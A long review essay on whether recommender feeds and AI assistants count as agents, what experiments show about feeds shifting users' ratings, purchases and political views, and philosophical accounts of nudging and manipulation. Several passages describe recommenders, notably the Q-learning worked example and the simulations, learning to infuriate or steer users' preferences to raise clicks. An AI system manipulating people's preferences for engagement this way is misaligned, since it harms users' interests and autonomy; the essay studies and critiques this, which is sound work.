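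Miehling and colleagues base their definition on that of Kenton and colleagues, but treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has *functional agency* if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They distinguish three kinds of adaptation: adjusting to the context without changing the parameters, updating the parameters, and reflecting on one's whole approach, as a person might when she gives up on trial and error and looks for a rule. They rate language models as adapting only in the first way. They also rate these models as representing only which responses go with which prompts, which is less than a self-driving car represents about steering. That second rating applies to a language model by itself, whereas an assistant with access to a website can press a button and observe the result.

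The assistant switched buttons because the buttons' effects had changed, which is close to what the definition requires. A sceptic could say that nothing adapted, because the model is one fixed function from text to next step and "if the basket is empty, try the other button" was already implicit in it. The parameters did not adapt, but that seems a poor reason to deny that the assistant did. If we could write out everything a travel agent is disposed to do in every situation, her learning would also look like a long fixed rule.

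The assistant passes this test only for changes that it can notice or is told about. If the site began sending tickets to the wrong address without notice, the assistant would keep booking. A human travel agent would do the same until a customer complained, but she would still remember the complaint the following week, whereas an assistant without lasting memory would have to be told again.

A frozen feed can also adapt to some extent. If it uses the man's viewing history and he starts to skip the chess videos, it will show him fewer. But it can respond only to the patterns in clicks and watch time that its training prepared it for, and he can't tell it that chess is making him miserable. An assistant can usually respond to a much wider range of information about the effects of its actions. The graded version of the test therefore favours the assistant if we leave out the training of both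 systems.

The effects a system adapts to also matter. The booking assistant adapts to what happens to the ticket, but the task gives it no reason to adapt to changes in the woman's taste in trains. If she asked it to help her stop wanting cigarettes, it might change its approach whenever her cravings came back. It would then be influencing her preferences in a goal-directed way, at her request.

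### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

Some of these verdicts changed depending on whether we included the training process. Abel and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because any measurement of agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of commitments the observer must make first. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to reach that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on such a commitment.

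One example of a boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. When a person holds a stick, we may count it as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. For a feed, we could draw the boundary around the frozen policy, or include the retraining and the staff who supervise it. Goals are also hard to infer from behaviour. A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, so we need some further principle to rule it out. One observer may count any change in output as adaptation, while another sees a fixed rule that always gives the same output for the same input. The argument with the sceptic about the ticket assistant was a dispute of this kind.

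On the source of action, Abel and colleagues can cite their opponents, Kenton and colleagues, who accept that their own method's results depend on which variables we include. Their example is a thermometer. If we model the blueprint, the thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint counts as the decision and correct readings as the goal. Making the thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the thermometer becomes the goal if we leave out whether its readings are correct.

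The method could lead someone to conclude wrongly that a feed changes people's tastes as an end in itself. Suppose a researcher records what a feed shows and how people's tastes change, but has no data on clicks. Even if the feed changes tastes to get clicks, the method could label the change in tastes as the feed's goal, because clicks are missing from the model. A researcher with the click data would call the same change a means.

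Still, some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a formal proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work. They suggest that we might select frames by how well they predict or explain, which is Dennett's idea again. To predict what a feed will be doing to people next year, we should include the retraining in the frame, because it will determine next year's feed. To predict how an assistant will cope with a broken website this afternoon, we can mostly ignore its training.

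Once we have fixed a frame, the result no longer depends on us. A feed that uses a model trained on the records of past readers would show the calm post if angry posts put people off, whether or not anyone finds it useful to call the feed an agent. The objection is stronger against comparisons that change frame halfway, such as those that consider a feed together with its training, its company's experiments and years of user data, but an assistant only in a single conversation. This makes the feed look like an agent and the assistant like a tool, even though the assistant also came out of a long training process. If we include training in both cases, both can pass the test of Kenton and colleagues, and if we exclude it in both cases, the assistant does better.

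The following table separates the running system from its training. Most entries apply an account's criteria to systems that weren't rated in the account itself.

| Account | Chronological feed | Retrained click predictor | Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Request-executing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts from beliefs and desires | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | Disputed |
| A goal helps to predict it | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
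| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | Interactive only | All three, if we include retraining | All three, if we include training | All three during a long task, if we track only its behaviour |
| Running system would adapt if its effects changed | No | No, between retrainings | Generally not, once frozen | Yes, for changes it can learn about |
| System with its training or design would adapt | Yes, if its designers respond to its effects | Yes, for whatever it predicts | Yes, including for users' tastes if they affect reward | Yes, for whatever its training rewards |
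| Dimension on which it could rate highest | Efficacy | Efficacy | Efficacy | Goal complexity |

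## What experiments show about feeds and users' preferences

A recommender can have an incentive to change its users, and can adjust what it shows them to do so, without changing them much. Researchers have run experiments with real users, but most measured something other than preferences. In some, researchers asked people how much they liked a sitcom or a joke. In others, they recorded what people would pay for, watch or follow, and in several of the largest they asked about politics.

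### Ratings that pull other ratings

The most direct tests are laboratory experiments. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three experiments on whether a system's predicted rating affects the rating people then give. In the first, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also saw what they believed was a recommender's prediction of their rating, but the researchers had made it up and always set it at either 1.5 or 4.5. People who saw 4.5 before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, compared with 2.78 for those who saw 1.5 and 3.22 for those who saw no prediction. The gap between the high and low groups was 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind.

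Some people saw the prediction only after they had watched the episode, and the gap was about as large, with averages of 3.43 and 2.88. The prediction came too late to change how much they enjoyed the episode, so it probably affected how they chose a rating. The researchers told another group that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative. In that group, the gap was only 0.25 stars, too small to distinguish from chance. People seem to have been influenced by the prediction because they trusted its source.

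The second experiment used a real recommender, which predicted how much each of 197 people would like a show they hadn't seen. The researchers showed some people the true prediction, and raised or lowered it by 1.5 stars for others. Ratings were 0.40 stars above the true prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group, so a three-star difference in the displayed prediction changed ratings by about half a star. Seeing the true prediction had no effect compared with seeing no prediction.

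In the third, 61 people rated jokes while the researchers distorted the predictions by up to 1.5 stars in either direction. Ratings moved by 0.35 stars on average for each star of distortion. The correlation between distortion and rating averaged 0.37 but varied widely between people, from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people moved slightly away from the prediction.

These effects can also mislead the company that owns the recommender. Suppose a woman would give a joke 3 stars, but the system wrongly predicts 4 and shows her the prediction. If she is typical, she gives the joke 3.35. The company records an error of 0.65 stars when the true error was 1 star. It also stores the 3.35 as evidence of her taste, so the next version of the system will learn partly from this version's mistake.

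In *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the researchers conclude from this work that recommendations shape consumers' preferences as well as reflecting them. But some of the effect may come from how people use a rating scale. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared ways of displaying a predicted rating and found that pictures biased people's ratings less than numbers did, although no display removed the bias. They traced part of it to "scale compatibility", meaning that the prediction and the answer use the same units. Someone who has just read "4.5 stars" may give a sitcom a higher rating without liking it more.

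That was only one of the causes. The shows and jokes were also new, so people may have had no settled preference until someone asked. If they formed one on the spot, the prediction may have helped to shape it. People gave their ratings within minutes, so the experiments don't show how long such a preference lasts, or whether anyone who had just watched one episode wanted to see a second a month later.

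### What people pay for and watch

The same group then studied how ratings affect what people will pay, which is measured in money rather than stars. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports three experiments with digital songs. In the first, the researchers gave songs random ratings, and participants were willing to pay more for songs with higher ratings, even after the researchers controlled for participants' tastes and backgrounds. Distorting the ratings from a real recommender had similar effects. According to Carlson School of Management's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015), each extra star raised the price people would pay by 10 to 15%.

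A buyer who hasn't heard a song might sensibly treat the stars as information about it, in which case they would change her belief about the song but not her preference. The third experiment tested this by having people listen to a sample immediately before they named a price. The stars still influenced the prices. This weakens the explanation that the stars changed only beliefs, but doesn't rule it out, since a listener may doubt her own judgment after hearing a song once. Like the sitcom ratings, the prices are judgments made at one moment, and we don't know whether people who offered more for a song went on to play it more often.

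*The Economics of Recommender Systems*, a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, gives more support to the explanation that recommendations change users' beliefs. A recommendation could lead someone to watch a film by bringing it to her notice or by persuading her that she would enjoy it. The experiment separated these effects by randomising the treatment of individual films for each user and asking users what they expected of films they hadn't seen. Recommendations increased viewing by more than bringing films to users' notice could explain, and the results supported the idea that they did so by changing what users believed about the films.

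A recommender can therefore have a large effect on what people watch without changing what they want, just as the film review led a man who wanted a comedy to choose a different one. It is less clear whether this holds for short videos. People consult a film site for advice on how to spend two hours, but they rarely stop to form an expectation about the next clip when scrolling through a video feed.

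### What engagement ranking picks

A feed that responded only to existing wants would presumably show people the posts they say they want. In a preregistered study, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined whether Twitter (now X) did this. They compared the posts its engagement-based algorithm picked with those a chronological feed would have shown, and asked users about both. The algorithm amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side.

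Milli and colleagues also found that users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked for them. The algorithm had learned what people respond to, which in politics was evidently a poor predictor of what they say they want. A ranking based on users' stated preferences would have contained fewer angry, partisan and hostile posts, but it might also have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly see views like their own.

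The audit compared users' feeds with their preferences on the day they answered. It found a mismatch, which isn't evidence that the feeds changed what users wanted. If anything, it suggests that years of engagement ranking hadn't made users want everything the ranking picked. They might have objected even more strongly before they joined the platform, but the audit didn't measure their preferences then.

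In a longer trial, Northwestern researchers compared three feeds over two months and surveyed users every week (Northwestern University, 2026). The study covered roughly 20 million posts. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as X and Meta do, and the control feed was chronological. The researchers designed the third to reduce the influence of extreme users. It gave less prominence to people who post constantly and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive discussion more likely. The redesigned feed reduced users' exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

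This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a calmer feed. On preferences, it mainly suggests that people don't need toxic posts to enjoy themselves. The weekly surveys asked about partisan hostility, the tone of online discussion and users' experience of the platform. A person could enjoy two feeds equally even if each slowly changed her tastes in a different way, and questions about enjoyment wouldn't reveal the difference.

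### Political attitudes on Facebook and X

Experiments on political feeds have been larger, but they measure attitudes, which are an imperfect measure of preferences. Whether someone thinks a criminal investigation is fair depends heavily on what they believe about the facts. Ranking crime above healthcare as a priority is closer to a preference, but that ranking can also change because someone comes to believe that crime is rising.

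In the best-known of the earlier trials, run with Meta during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Many people took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little influence on politics.

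Gauthier and colleagues point out a gap in that argument, since the users in the Meta trial had already been on algorithmic feeds. If those feeds had changed them earlier in a way that persists without the algorithm, removing it would have no effect. To test this, researchers also need to switch the algorithm on for people who haven't been using it.

X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, which made it possible to compare the two in an experiment. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without help from X. They paid each participant to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so some people switched feeds and others kept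 the one they had. About 85% said they had stuck to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and otherwise similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
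| Thinks the investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on was statistically significant except the last, which narrowly missed. No effect of switching it off was significant, even though that comparison included about three times as many people. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to the 55th percentile. That is a small change for one person, but it could matter on a platform with millions of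 users.

A likely explanation is the mix of posts in each feed. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting. Posts in the algorithmic feed were about 20% more likely to be conservative than those in the chronological feed, but only 3% more likely to be liberal. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Entertainment posts also increased by more than 20%, so most of what the algorithm promoted had little to do with political persuasion.

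Some of the people who switched to the algorithm then began to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so these people would still see the activists' posts after switching the algorithm off. The researchers examined what chronological feeds would contain at the end of the trial, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts among people who had switched to the algorithm than among those who had never left the chronological feed. This could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect in either trial.

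People had chosen their original feeds, however, and the two groups differed. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, used X more often and were more likely to have been to college. Gauthier and colleagues found that adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But they acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control. If these people react more strongly to new content, the contrast would not be evidence of lasting effects.

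The change also seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, although the sample was too small to be sure. The algorithm may have strengthened leanings that people already had. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or their *affective polarisation*, how much more warmly they feel towards their own side than towards the other. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues may shift quickly, while deeper political identities take much longer than a few weeks to change.

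Changing a feed in a different way can quickly shift people's feelings towards the other political side. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues report that this influenced affective polarisation. Because Piccardi and colleagues designed the ranking to vary hostility, their result is evidence about what a feed could do, but it doesn't show that X's own ranking has the same effect.

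Leaving a platform may also affect people more than changing how it ranks posts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported support for Trump, but by too little to meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. Both results fit the explanation about followed accounts, because people who leave stop seeing those accounts. But they would also lose their friends' posts, their groups and the habit of checking, so these experiments can't isolate the algorithm's effect.

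The shift in policy priorities is the best candidate for a change in wants caused by X's algorithm. But a user who had read more posts about crime might have ranked it higher because she thought there was more of it, and she might have ranked it lower again after seeing the official figures. The trial didn't establish whether users' wants had changed or only their beliefs. Following an activist is a choice, but continuing to follow her takes no effort, so continued following is weak evidence of a continuing want.

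### Recommenders trained on simulated people

In a simulation, researchers can track users' preferences directly because they program those preferences themselves. Evans and Kasirzadeh built a simulation to test whether a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would learn to change its users' politics. They relied on a 2018 finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) reports that when Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated users reacted this way, even a simple learning algorithm learned to tamper with their preferences.

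The algorithm, *Q-learning*, estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation, now and later, and corrects its estimates as results come in. It usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a click at the next step counts as 0.9 of a click now, and a click at the step after that counts as 0.81.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate user clicks on 30% of the posts she sees. An infuriating post from the other side would get a click only 10% of the time, but it would harden her views, and she would then click on 50% of the posts from her own side. The expected totals are:

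leave her alone = 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.0

infuriate her first = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 4.6

The algorithm would therefore learn to infuriate her. Suppose instead that the opposing post makes her more open-minded, and that she then clicks on only 20% of posts. Showing her the post would bring in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.9, and the algorithm would learn not to show it. The influence in the first case is therefore goal-directed. The outcome also depends heavily on what the programmer assumes about people.

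Sparr extended this work to a recommender whose owner wants to influence users. He simulated people with political beliefs along a spectrum and trained separate recommenders with rewards for polarising or depolarising them. He aimed to show that such tampering could become feasible as recommenders and models of users improve. He says he didn't set out to prove that it happens now, or even that it is possible with current techniques.

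In simulations from 2022, Carroll and colleagues found that a long-horizon recommender drove users' preferences towards one spot. They also simulated users whose feed picked items at random. Those users' preferences stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction, so by this baseline the move towards one spot was not a natural shift.

Carroll and colleagues also used the simulation to test a method that a platform could apply to its own records. They trained a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from everything she had seen and picked so far. They couldn't check those estimates directly, so they trained the network to produce estimates that predicted her next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the network estimates her preferences, simulates her choice from what the new recommender would show, adds that choice to her history and repeats.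 In the simulation, its forecasts were almost as good as those of a method that was given the exact rules for how users' preferences changed.

They then scored each recommender by how far it moved people from the preferences they would have had with a random feed. Each time a user picks an item, the score adds the difference between how much the user values it now and how much they would have valued it with a random feed. The man whose feed made him a chess fan valued a chess video at 0.9 in June but would have valued it at 0.5 with a random feed, so each one he picks adds 0.4. A platform could raise an alarm when the total gets high.

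In this form, though, the score would not detect that the woman lost interest in local news after her feed dropped it. It counts only the items people pick, and she no longer sees any local news to pick. If she values everything else as before, her score is zero. Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace this one. A better one would have to include how much people value things the feed leaves out.

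A simulation can prove that a certain kind of training is enough to influence users who behave as the simulation assumes, and it can expose faults in a method before anyone relies on it. It can't establish whether real users behave that way, which also makes the forecasting method's success hard to confirm outside the simulation. The researchers could compare the forecasts with the simulated users' true preferences, but with real people they would have only the choices and would have to assume they knew how choices reflect preferences.

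### Lasting changes and deliberate steering

None of these experiments establishes that a feed caused a lasting change in what people want. The laboratory studies measured ratings and prices within a single session. The X trial comes closest, but its final survey took place while people were still being paid to use their assigned feeds. Gauthier and colleagues base their inference that the effects persist on the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off, and on the accounts that people continue to follow. Researchers could test persistence more directly by switching the algorithm on for people who don't use it, then switching it off after a few months. Six months later, they could ask these people what they want as well as what they believe, and whether they are glad of any change.

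The lack of proof isn't good evidence that feeds don't change what people want, since hardly anyone has looked for such changes in this way. Seven weeks is also short compared with the years many people spend on a platform. A teenager whose feed led her to take up guitar music would not appear in any of these results, because the long trials asked about politics and the studies of taste lasted minutes.

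There is even less evidence that a deployed system aimed to change its users. The trials varied what people saw and measured how they responded. Testing for an aim would require varying how people respond and checking whether the system changes what it shows. The recommender's owner could try this by retraining it on groups of users who react differently. Outside researchers usually can't, and platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers.

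The conservative tilt of X's feed doesn't settle the matter either. Elon Musk owned the platform by 2023, and Gauthier and colleagues say that effects like those they found depend on an owner's preferences. But they also cite a study which found that Twitter's first feed algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content under different owners. The posts X's algorithm promoted in 2023 had several times as many likes, reposts and comments as those in the chronological feed. A system that only predicted engagement could have produced the tilt if conservative activists attracted more engagement, and any change in users' opinions would then have been a side effect.

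The systems in the simulations that steer people in a goal-directed way steer only simulated users. Companies have used the same general kind of training, reinforcement learning, with real users. Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube, Meta and others in which it significantly improved the performance of working recommenders. But we can't tell from a rise in engagement whether those recommenders got better at serving users' existing wants or changed those wants.

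## Persuasion, nudging and manipulation: does influence need an intention?

A rise in watch time doesn't show how a system kept people watching. It may have found them better videos, misled them about poor ones, or started the next video before they left. These methods act on different parts of a person's decision, though critics of feeds tend to call them all manipulation. Philosophers disagree about whether a system can manipulate someone if nobody meant it to.

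### Ways to get a second view

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, study programs whose reward depends on what a person does. Such a program has a model of its users, acts on it, and updates it after seeing how they respond. In the paper's model, the user picks the action with the highest expected utility:

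EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *a*, *s*) · *U*(*a*, *s*′)

Here *s* is the user's current situation, *a* is an action she could take, and *s*′ is a possible outcome. *P* is the probability she gives to that outcome, and *U* is how much she values it. Burr and colleagues add that real people rarely work this out in full and often rely on shortcuts.

Suppose that at 10:30 p.m. a woman finishes a video about making dumplings. She values going to bed now at 5. The site has another dumpling video, which she would value at 10 if it taught her something and at 0 otherwise. She thinks there is a 40% chance it would, so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, and she decides to go to bed. The table shows how the site could get her to watch a second video anyway. The numbers are invented.

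| Route | What the site does | What changes | Bed | Second video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Shows her that the video covers a fold she got wrong, which raises the chance to 70% | Her beliefs, for a good reason | 5 | 7 |
| Deception | Promises a trick that isn't in the video, which also raises her estimate to 70% | Her beliefs, falsely | 5 | 7 |
| Trading | Finds her a different video with a 60% chance of teaching her something | The quality of what is on offer | 5 | 6 |
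| Coercion | Lets her save the first recipe, worth 4 to her, only after she watches another video | The actions open to her | 5 | 8 |
| Nudging | Starts the second video after five seconds unless she stops it | How she reaches a decision | 5 | 4 |

Burr and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence without deception or coercion, and divide it into trading and nudging. Philosophers often use the word more narrowly, to mean giving someone reasons, so the table lists rational persuasion separately.

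The site gets the same view whether it persuades the woman or deceives her, and she finds out that she was deceived only when the trick fails to appear. True statements can also deceive. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real crashes. A site could similarly advertise a dull video by showing its one useful second.

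Trading benefits both sides, and it is what recommenders are supposed to do. But Burr and colleagues stress that a trading system models the user's utility without adopting it as its own. A trading feed shows a user a good video to get a click. If a worse video would earn more advertising money, the feed might have a reason to show that one instead.

In the coercion case, she would normally save the recipe and go to bed, for a total of 9. Once the site removes that option, she must choose between going to bed without the recipe, worth 5, and staying up, worth 4 + 4 = 8. "Coercion" is a strong word for this, and Burr and colleagues call a similar case, an advert that users can't skip, a mild form of it. Even when more is at stake, it can be hard to tell whether people were coerced. They describe a German antitrust case that raised the question of whether Facebook had used its popularity to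 coerce people into accepting its terms on personal data, or whether users were free to refuse.

The nudge is the only route in the table that leaves her with something she currently values less than the alternative. It works because she doesn't stop to compare the two.

None of these routes has to change her preferences. In every row, a useful video is still worth 10 to her and going to bed is still worth 5. Burr and colleagues call lasting changes in a user's beliefs or utilities *second-order effects* (a different idea from Frankfurt's second-order desires). Suppose that after three months of late nights, the site has shaped what she wants, and she now values a useful video at 15. The expected value of watching is then 0.4 × 15 = 6, which is more than the 5 she gets from going to bed, so she stays up even if the site never starts a video for her.

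Burr and colleagues' main example of a change in utilities is behavioural addiction, though in 2018 they thought there was too little evidence to say that social media causes it. They also describe how such a change could build up. If a rewarding video makes a user want another, each view makes the next more likely, whereas someone who books a holiday no longer needs a booking and leaves the site.

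### What a nudge changes

Thaler and Sunstein use the term *choice architecture* for the way someone's options are arranged. By their definition, which Burr and colleagues quote, a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Autoplay meets this condition if one tap stops it. Autoplay would be harder to call a mere nudge if the site buried the setting in a menu.

Autoplay needn't change what the woman wants. She prefers going to bed throughout, and would go if the site turned autoplay off. The same seems true of organ donation defaults. Registrations rise greatly when people are donors unless they opt out, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to inertia and the mental effort of changing a default. Neither inertia nor effort makes anyone keener to donate. Reordering a list may also change only what people choose, although Burr and colleagues write that it alters their preferences. Over time,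 though, a nudge may change what people want too, as with the fruit in the canteen.

A nudge can also help someone do what she already wants. Burr and colleagues describe a fitness tracker that works out a good moment to remind its wearer of a bedtime she has committed to. On the same evening, the woman's watch might nudge her towards bed while the video site nudges her to stay up.

Hausman and Welch object that nudges may threaten a person's control over her own choosing, and this objection applies even if her wants stay the same. If a site gives her a reason to watch the second video, she can consider it and reject it, but she has nothing to consider if the site relies on her being slow to reach for the button. Her action then reflects the designer's tactics as well as her own judgment of the options.

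Thaler and Sunstein reply that some choice architecture is unavoidable. Some item has to come first in a list, and when a video ends, the site must either start another or not. Burr and colleagues accept this and infer that a system that controls how options appear always nudges its users in some way.

The reply works against anyone who wants a site with no arrangement, but it doesn't justify any particular arrangement. A company that tests autoplay and keeps it because people fail to stop it has chosen to benefit from that failure. It could instead ask users at midday whether they want autoplay late at night. Burr and colleagues also mention proposals for nudges that make people think more, such as a prompt that stops someone from sharing an emotional news story until she has considered whether she trusts it.

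### Nudges that adapt to the person

A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges everyone in the same way. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the word *hypernudge* for a nudge that software personalises, continually updating what a person sees as her behaviour changes. The software can also use data from many other people to improve later nudges.

For example, the video site might try countdowns of different lengths on the dumpling fan. It might find that five seconds works best in the early evening and three seconds after ten, when she is tired. The engineers may never have thought about her tiredness. They only set the system to find the countdown that leads to the most viewing.

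Companies can already adapt to users in similar ways. According to Burr and colleagues, app developers can monitor players' attention and adjust a game just before they lose interest and leave. The paper also cites online studies by Matz and colleagues covering 3.5 million people, in which messages tailored to a person's extraversion or openness to experience got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored messages. Those clicks and purchases might not reflect a change in what people wanted.

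*Online Manipulation: Charting the Field* lists personalisation, opacity and users' lack of control among several "aggravating factors" that can make manipulation more effective or harder to avoid. These factors don't by themselves make an influence manipulative. For example, a watch that learned the best time to remind its wearer of her own bedtime would be personalised without being manipulative.

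A system that adapts to clicks may also have trouble distinguishing what people want from what they have a weakness for. In a 2012 experiment by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, a program learned to predict which news stories people would click on from their titles and short descriptions. The researchers used what it had learned about BBC readers to rank 33 news outlets by appeal, and several tabloids ranked above the BBC. Burr and colleagues ask why those readers don't just read tabloids, and suggest that such systems may learn what people can't resist. Another explanation is that people go to the BBC for serious news and enjoy an occasional lighter story there.

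If the woman began to stop the countdown in time and the site responded by shortening it, the site's influence on her choices would be goal-directed. But the site might neither change her preferences nor try to.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, Autonomy, and Manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Carroll and colleagues quote a version that also requires the influence to be intentional. Influence counts as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting their decision.

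By this definition, a countdown that everyone can see is probably not manipulative. A feed that secretly picked sad videos for the woman because she watches them longer when she is tired would come closer to manipulation. But if the engineers designed the feed only to increase watch time, and it found her weakness by trial and error, it is unclear who had the required intention.

In *Online Manipulation* (2018), Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation undermines a person's autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. They argue that researchers need evidence to show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy, and can't make it true by definition.

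In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York. He hides nothing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore them, but starts to doubt her decision.

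Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a victim who happened to notice it would not have been manipulated. He thinks this puts the emphasis on the victim rather than the manipulator, and could encourage governments to teach the public to notice tricks when they should be restraining the people who use them. His opponents could reply that the manipulator had still attempted manipulation, but he notes that Susser and colleagues count only successful attempts as manipulation.

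Dropping secrecy as a requirement for manipulation creates a difficulty that Klenk calls the demarcation dilemma. When a person knows about the influence, it is hard to say what is wrong with it if she goes along willingly, and it may look like coercion if she goes along unwillingly. He therefore proposes *careless influence* as the mark of manipulation instead. Someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so.

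Autoplay would usually count as manipulative, because the company aims to keep the woman watching and would use the countdown whether or not it helped her see a reason to continue. Even an accurate caption could be manipulative. If the company chose "shows the fold from the first video" to help her decide, the caption isn't manipulative. But it is manipulative if the company chose those words only because they get clicks and would have used misleading ones just as readily, even though she learns the same true fact.

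Klenk applies this test to notifications from the meditation app Headspace. He asks whether its designers would have chosen them even if they hadn't revealed any reasons to be mindful. If they would have, because they only wanted people to use the app more, the notifications are manipulative. (The passage in his paper has the yes and no the wrong way round, but his definition makes the meaning clear.)

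This account counts a lot of influence as manipulative, including much ordinary selling and some of what parents do with small children. Many of Burr and colleagues' trades would also count, since a trading system may show someone a good video regardless of whether she can see why it is good. Klenk accepts these results because he doesn't use "manipulative" as a term of condemnation. This makes his account consistent, but it also means that calling a feed manipulative no longer establishes that its influence is wrong.

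On Klenk's account, a manipulator must aim to influence someone but needn't intend to hide anything or do any harm. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness and some manipulators plan very carefully. They are indifferent only to whether their method reveals reasons.

A company can have such an aim, but it is harder to say whether its feed can. Klenk suggests that machines may be unable to avoid manipulation because most can't understand causes, let alone reasons. His argument is less convincing for a language model, which can list the reasons for and against a second video if the woman asks. But this ability doesn't mean that the model chose its answer in order to reveal those reasons.

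It may help to separate what the manipulator does from what happens to the other person. *Manipulation, Injustice, and Technology* defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained, in the relevant sense, by an injustice. Technology can produce or enable an injustice without intending anything, so on this account it can manipulate people. It is then difficult to decide which influences are unjust. An engineer and a critic who disagree about whether autoplay manipulates people will probably also disagree about whether it is unjust.

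### Can a machine manipulate by itself?

In their chapter *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson defend a view of manipulation that doesn't require intention. Their blog post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* discusses an objection to this view. In the example, someone sets off a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. This bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him, so bypassing someone's reason isn't enough for manipulation.

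Pepp and colleagues consider two responses. We could revise the intention-free view so that it covers algorithms but leaves out cases like Daniel's, or we could admit that we don't know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. They are optimistic about revising the view.

One possible revision is to consider why the influence exists. The other person's effect on Daniel may be an accident. If a feed plays a song that reminds the woman of an old boyfriend, and she keeps watching, that could be an accident too. But suppose the feed keeps picking such songs because training reinforced whatever held her attention while her judgment was weak. Her weak judgment then helps explain why the feed picks them, even if no human or machine ever thought about it.

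This would make manipulation possible without a mind or a plan. It would also mean that some harmful accidents, such as a single song that ruins the woman's week, don't count as manipulation. That seems right, though she may still have a good complaint about the harm.

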